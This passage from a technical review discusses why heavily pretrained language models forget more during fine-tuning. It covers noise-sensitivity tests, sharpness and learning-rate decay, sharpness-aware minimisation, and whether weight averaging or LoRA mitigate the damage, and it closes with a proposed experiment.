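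They first added random noise of a fixed size to the finished weights and measured how much worse the models predicted web text. The damage grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens. At first the base model improved faster than its sensitivity to noise grew, so longer pretraining still gave a better model after the noise was added. Later the sensitivity grew faster, and longer pretraining gave a worse model. With more noise, this turning point came earlier.

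Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. How far the weights moved depended mainly on the learning rate and hardly at all on the length of pretraining, so the heavily pretrained models forgot more even though their weights moved about as far as those of models pretrained for less time.

In practice, developers choose a learning rate for each model, and a more sensitive model may do best with a lower one. Springer and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using the rate that worked best on each new task. In four of the six tasks they highlight, the loss on web text still eventually rose with longer pretraining. In two, performance on the new task got worse. A rate below the best one could delay the damage to old abilities, but the model then learned the new task less well.

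### What a penalty on movement achieves

Springer and colleagues also proved a theorem about penalties that keep a two-layer linear network near its starting point. The network learns the features of its pretraining task one at a time, strongest first. Fine-tuning changes the strengths of the features already learned, but a feature that pretraining never reached stays at zero during fine-tuning. Each newly learned feature therefore improves the base model but also adds something that fine-tuning can damage.

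Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the old task and 3 in the new one. The error on each task is the squared distance between the network's strength and the right one. With a penalty of strength λ, fine-tuning ends at

final strength = old strength + (new strength − old strength)/(1 + λ)

| Treatment of the feature | Final strength | Error on old task | Error on new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining stopped before learning it | 0 | 1 | 9 |
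| Learned, then fine-tuned with no penalty | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Learned, then fine-tuned with λ = 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Learned, then fine-tuned with λ = 3 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

Without a penalty, the network ends up worse at the old task than if pretraining had stopped sooner. With λ = 3 it does better on both tasks than the network that never learned the feature, though it gives up some of the gain on the new task. The theorem makes this general: a stronger penalty delays the point at which more pretraining starts to do harm, and always raises the error on the new task. (The appendix states the delay with the inequality reversed, but its proof supports the version in the main text.)

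The formula for the final strength is also the formula for weight averaging, with α = 1/(1 + λ). The theorem applies it to the network's overall input–output map, whereas averaging in practice acts on each layer separately, so the two match only roughly. Still, the theorem gives some support for averaging after long pretraining. It gives less for LoRA, since the penalty limits the size of the change but not its rank.

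### More tokens or a falling learning rate

Rofin and colleagues think the damage comes from how pretraining ends. They attribute it to sharpness, which measures how steeply the pretraining loss rises when the weights move a fixed distance. In simple networks trained by gradient descent, the largest curvature of the loss tends to grow until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near that value, so halving the learning rate doubles the limit. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of pretraining, which would let the model settle into a sharper region.

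Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness in large models by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. Sharpness rose during pretraining in all five models they tested. SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B were the most informative, because their developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Sharpness in these two models stayed flat during the constant phase, even as they processed more tokens, and then climbed quickly when the learning rate fell. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints at a fixed high learning rate, forgetting jumped at the same point in pretraining.

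That timing is suggestive, but they concede that the evidence is correlational. A short direct test on SmolLM3 in their appendix did not show the rise that their explanation predicts.

Among the small models that Springer and colleagues pretrained, those trained on more tokens were more sensitive, even though every run finished at a learning rate of zero. This seems to contradict the explanation above, but longer runs also spend more time at low rates. Under the schedule they describe, the run of 128 billion tokens spent about 24 billion below a tenth of the peak rate, while the run of 4 billion spent about 0.7 billion. If sharpness needs time to build up at low rates, both findings could be right.

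Watts and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the role of the learning rate. They varied the length of the final decay while keeping the total at 192 billion tokens. In models with 60 million weights, shorter decays gave better trade-offs between learning and forgetting after fine-tuning on code. The shortest decay they tried, 5% of pretraining, gave the best trade-off, although a 20% decay gave the lowest pretraining loss. Higher peak learning rates also improved the trade-off, even when they made the base model worse. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) removes the decay entirely. Its models could look poor after pretraining but score best after instruction tuning on Tülu 3 data, on an average of AlpacaEval, MMLU and a test of truthfulness.

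So the decay very probably contributes to the damage, but these experiments don't show whether the number of tokens also matters by itself. That could be tested by running decays of the same length, in tokens, after constant phases of different lengths.

If learning-rate decay causes most of the harm, tokens per weight would be a poor guide to which models need a remedy. A model with 3,000 tokens per weight may be quite robust if its developers stopped training before lowering the learning rate. A developer with access to the weights could use the noise test instead.

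### Pretraining for flatter minima

A developer who controls pretraining can reduce sharpness directly, which averaging and LoRA aren't designed to do. Watts and colleagues did this with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the update at that point, and applies it to the original weights. This steers training towards regions where nearby weights also have a low loss. It roughly doubles the computation needed for each step.

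SAM caused less forgetting than the standard optimiser, AdamW, at equal loss on the fine-tuning task. Fine-tuning a 60-million-weight model on code after 192 billion pretraining tokens raised its pretraining loss by about 0.5 with AdamW and 0.1 with SAM, an increase 80% smaller. The advantage grew as pretraining rose from 12 billion to 192 billion tokens, or from 200 to 3,200 per weight. SAM also reduced forgetting when the two base models had the same pretraining loss, so the advantage wasn't just the result of slower training that stopped before the fragile stage.

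In the paper, with pretraining fixed at 800 tokens per weight, SAM's advantage was at least as large in models with 60 and 150 million weights as in one with 20 million. Sensitivity to fine-tuning therefore isn't confined to the smallest models, although all three are tiny by current standards.

Watts and colleagues ran a larger test on OLMo-2-1B, which had been pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it on another 50 billion with either SAM or the usual recipe. The SAM model then averaged 42.9 on a set of benchmarks, slightly below the other model's 43.2. After both were fine-tuned to the same loss, the SAM model had forgotten 31% less with MetaMath, a set of mathematics questions, 22% less with another mathematics dataset and 35% less with Tülu 3. The Tülu 3 result is the most relevant to alignment, and it is somewhat unexpected because SAM had helped the small models least on that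 dataset. SAM didn't reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on music-related text, and Watts and colleagues leave the reason open.

Limiting weight changes during fine-tuning can still help after flatter pretraining. Watts and colleagues also fine-tuned with elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to weights that matter to the old task, and the frontier was better when the base model had been pretrained with SAM. They didn't test LoRA or preference training. Most developers who fine-tune someone else's model can't change how it was pretrained, so they can only use remedies that work on the finished weights.

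### What doubled sharpness would mean for averaging

The quadratic approximation gives a first estimate: forgetting is half the squared length of the update times the curvature along it. Suppose full fine-tuning lowers a model's score on its old abilities by 4 points. If longer pretraining doubles the curvature and the update stays the same, the score drops by 8 points instead. Averaging at α = 0.5 leaves a quarter of the forgetting in each case, so the drops shrink to 1 point and 2 points. The model with longer pretraining recovers 6 points rather than 3, but the reduction in forgetting is 75% for both.

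As with model size, whether averaging helps the sharper model more depends on whether one measures the reduction in forgetting in points or as a share of the total. A developer with a fixed tolerance for forgetting is worse off with the sharper model. To lose no more than 2 points, the original model can use α = 0.71, but the sharper one has to go down to 0.5. If the loss on the new task is also quadratic, the original model keeps 91% of the gain on that task and the sharper one keeps 75%.

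LoRA's effect is harder to predict because it depends on where the extra curvature lies. Suppose a full fine-tuning update has two parts that each cause 2 points of forgetting, and LoRA makes only one of those parts. If pretraining doubles the curvature along either part, full fine-tuning causes 6 points of forgetting. LoRA still causes 2 if the doubling is along the part it leaves out, but 4 if it is along the part it uses. Nobody seems to have measured which case is closer to what happens in language models.

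The calculation also assumes that the update stays the same. If the best learning rate falls as a model gets sharper, the update gets shorter. A 29% reduction in length would exactly cancel a doubling of the curvature, and a larger reduction would leave the heavily pretrained model forgetting less than before. In the small models where Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the rate fell fast enough to prevent the damage in some tasks, but often it didn't.

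The quadratic approximation is less accurate for sharper models, and the evidence conflicts on whether it underestimates or overestimates forgetting. In an appendix, Springer and colleagues measured the loss along the straight line between a base model and a version fine-tuned to classify news stories, which is the line that averaging uses. For models pretrained on 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens, the approximation was accurate close to the base model, but further out the real loss was substantially higher than it predicted. Watts and colleagues found that the approximation usually overestimated forgetting in models fine-tuned on code, and that the overestimate was larger after longer pretraining.

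How much averaging helps depends on whether the formula underestimates or overestimates the forgetting from the full update. Suppose it predicts 8 points of forgetting for the full update and 2 for half of it, so that averaging would remove 75% of the forgetting. If the prediction for half the update is accurate, averaging removes 88% when the full update actually causes 16 points of forgetting, and 60% when it causes only 5. The news-classification result therefore suggests that averaging should help heavily pretrained models more than the formula implies, while the result for code suggests that it should help them less. The two sets of experiments used different models, data and tasks, any of which could account for the disagreement.

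### Experiments that come close

Springer and colleagues came closest to testing averaging at different lengths of pretraining when they interpolated between base and fine-tuned models. But they did this to check the approximation and plotted only the pretraining loss, so we can't tell whether averaging gave a better trade-off without scores on the new task. In their discussion, they mention averaging with the earlier model, as Wortsman and colleagues did with CLIP, as a possible remedy for catastrophic overtraining, but they didn't test it.

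*From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) varied the length of fine-tuning instead of pretraining. It merged versions of T5, an older language model, that had learned seven different tasks. With every merging method except plain averaging, the merged model was best when each version had trained for 256 steps. By 2,048 steps, accuracy had fallen by 4.5% with TIES and 4.6% with DARE. The study merged fine-tuned models with one another, so it has little bearing on averaging a fine-tuned model with an earlier one.

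*When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier, 2026) varies the length of pretraining. Its theory concerns a model with a single important direction, which pretraining has partly learned and a rank-one update has to complete. Better pretraining leaves a smaller error and a weaker signal to guide the update. In the simplest version, the signal shrinks in proportion to 1 − μ, where μ measures how much of the direction pretraining has already supplied. Fine-tuning can then make almost no progress for a long time.

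This was tested on small image classifiers by training checkpoints from different stages of pretraining with LoRA on a new task for 100 epochs each.

| Old task, then new task | Pretraining checkpoint | Accuracy on old task before LoRA | Accuracy on new task after LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, then clothing | 2 | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| Letters, then clothing | 5 | 91.1% | 80.2% |
| Letters, then clothing | 100 | 93.3% | 77.5% |
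| Everyday objects, then house numbers | 50 | 73.1% | 40.3% |
| Everyday objects, then house numbers | 100 | 75.3% | 37.5% |
| Everyday objects, then house numbers | 200 | 76.0% | 35.6% |

In both series, the last checkpoint was the best at the old task but the worst starting point for the new one. LoRA may therefore learn less after long pretraining, which is a reason to doubt that it works especially well there. But Nwemadji and colleagues didn't measure what the models forgot, and their main results don't include full fine-tuning, which might have been affected just as much. Their classifiers also trained on the same images many times, whereas most language models train mostly on fresh text.

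### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares averaging or LoRA with full fine-tuning, on both learning and forgetting, as pretraining gets longer. The idea that the remedies help heavily pretrained models most is therefore a conjecture, inferred from the growth in sensitivity.

A direct test would take checkpoints from pretraining runs at several model sizes, using the same numbers of tokens per weight for each size, say 20, 200, 1,000 and 3,000. Before fine-tuning, every checkpoint would need a learning-rate decay of the same length, so that a difference in decay wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of token count. The researchers would then fine-tune each checkpoint on alignment data with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, tuning the learning rates separately and raising LoRA's rank with the width of the matrices. They would compute the weight averages from the fully fine-tuned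 models, which requires no extra training.

Experiments to test this would compare full fine-tuning, weight averaging and low-rank updates at equal fine-tuning loss. They would report how much forgetting each remedy prevents, both in points and as a share of the forgetting under full fine-tuning. To answer the sceptics, the hyperparameter search for full fine-tuning should include low learning rates and early stopping. Also measuring calibration would show whether it follows the pretraining loss, which none of the work on sharpness has examined.

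Testing three sizes, four checkpoints per size, and six learning rates, with full fine-tuning and LoRA at two ranks, would take 216 fine-tuning runs. Watts and colleagues carried out more than 3,500, mostly on very small models, so the experiment is feasible at that scale. A rough test of averaging would need even less compute. It would involve fine-tuning the published OLMo-1B checkpoints again, averaging each result with its own base model at several values of α, and checking whether the assistant made from the 3-trillion-token checkpoint overtakes the one made from the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint.
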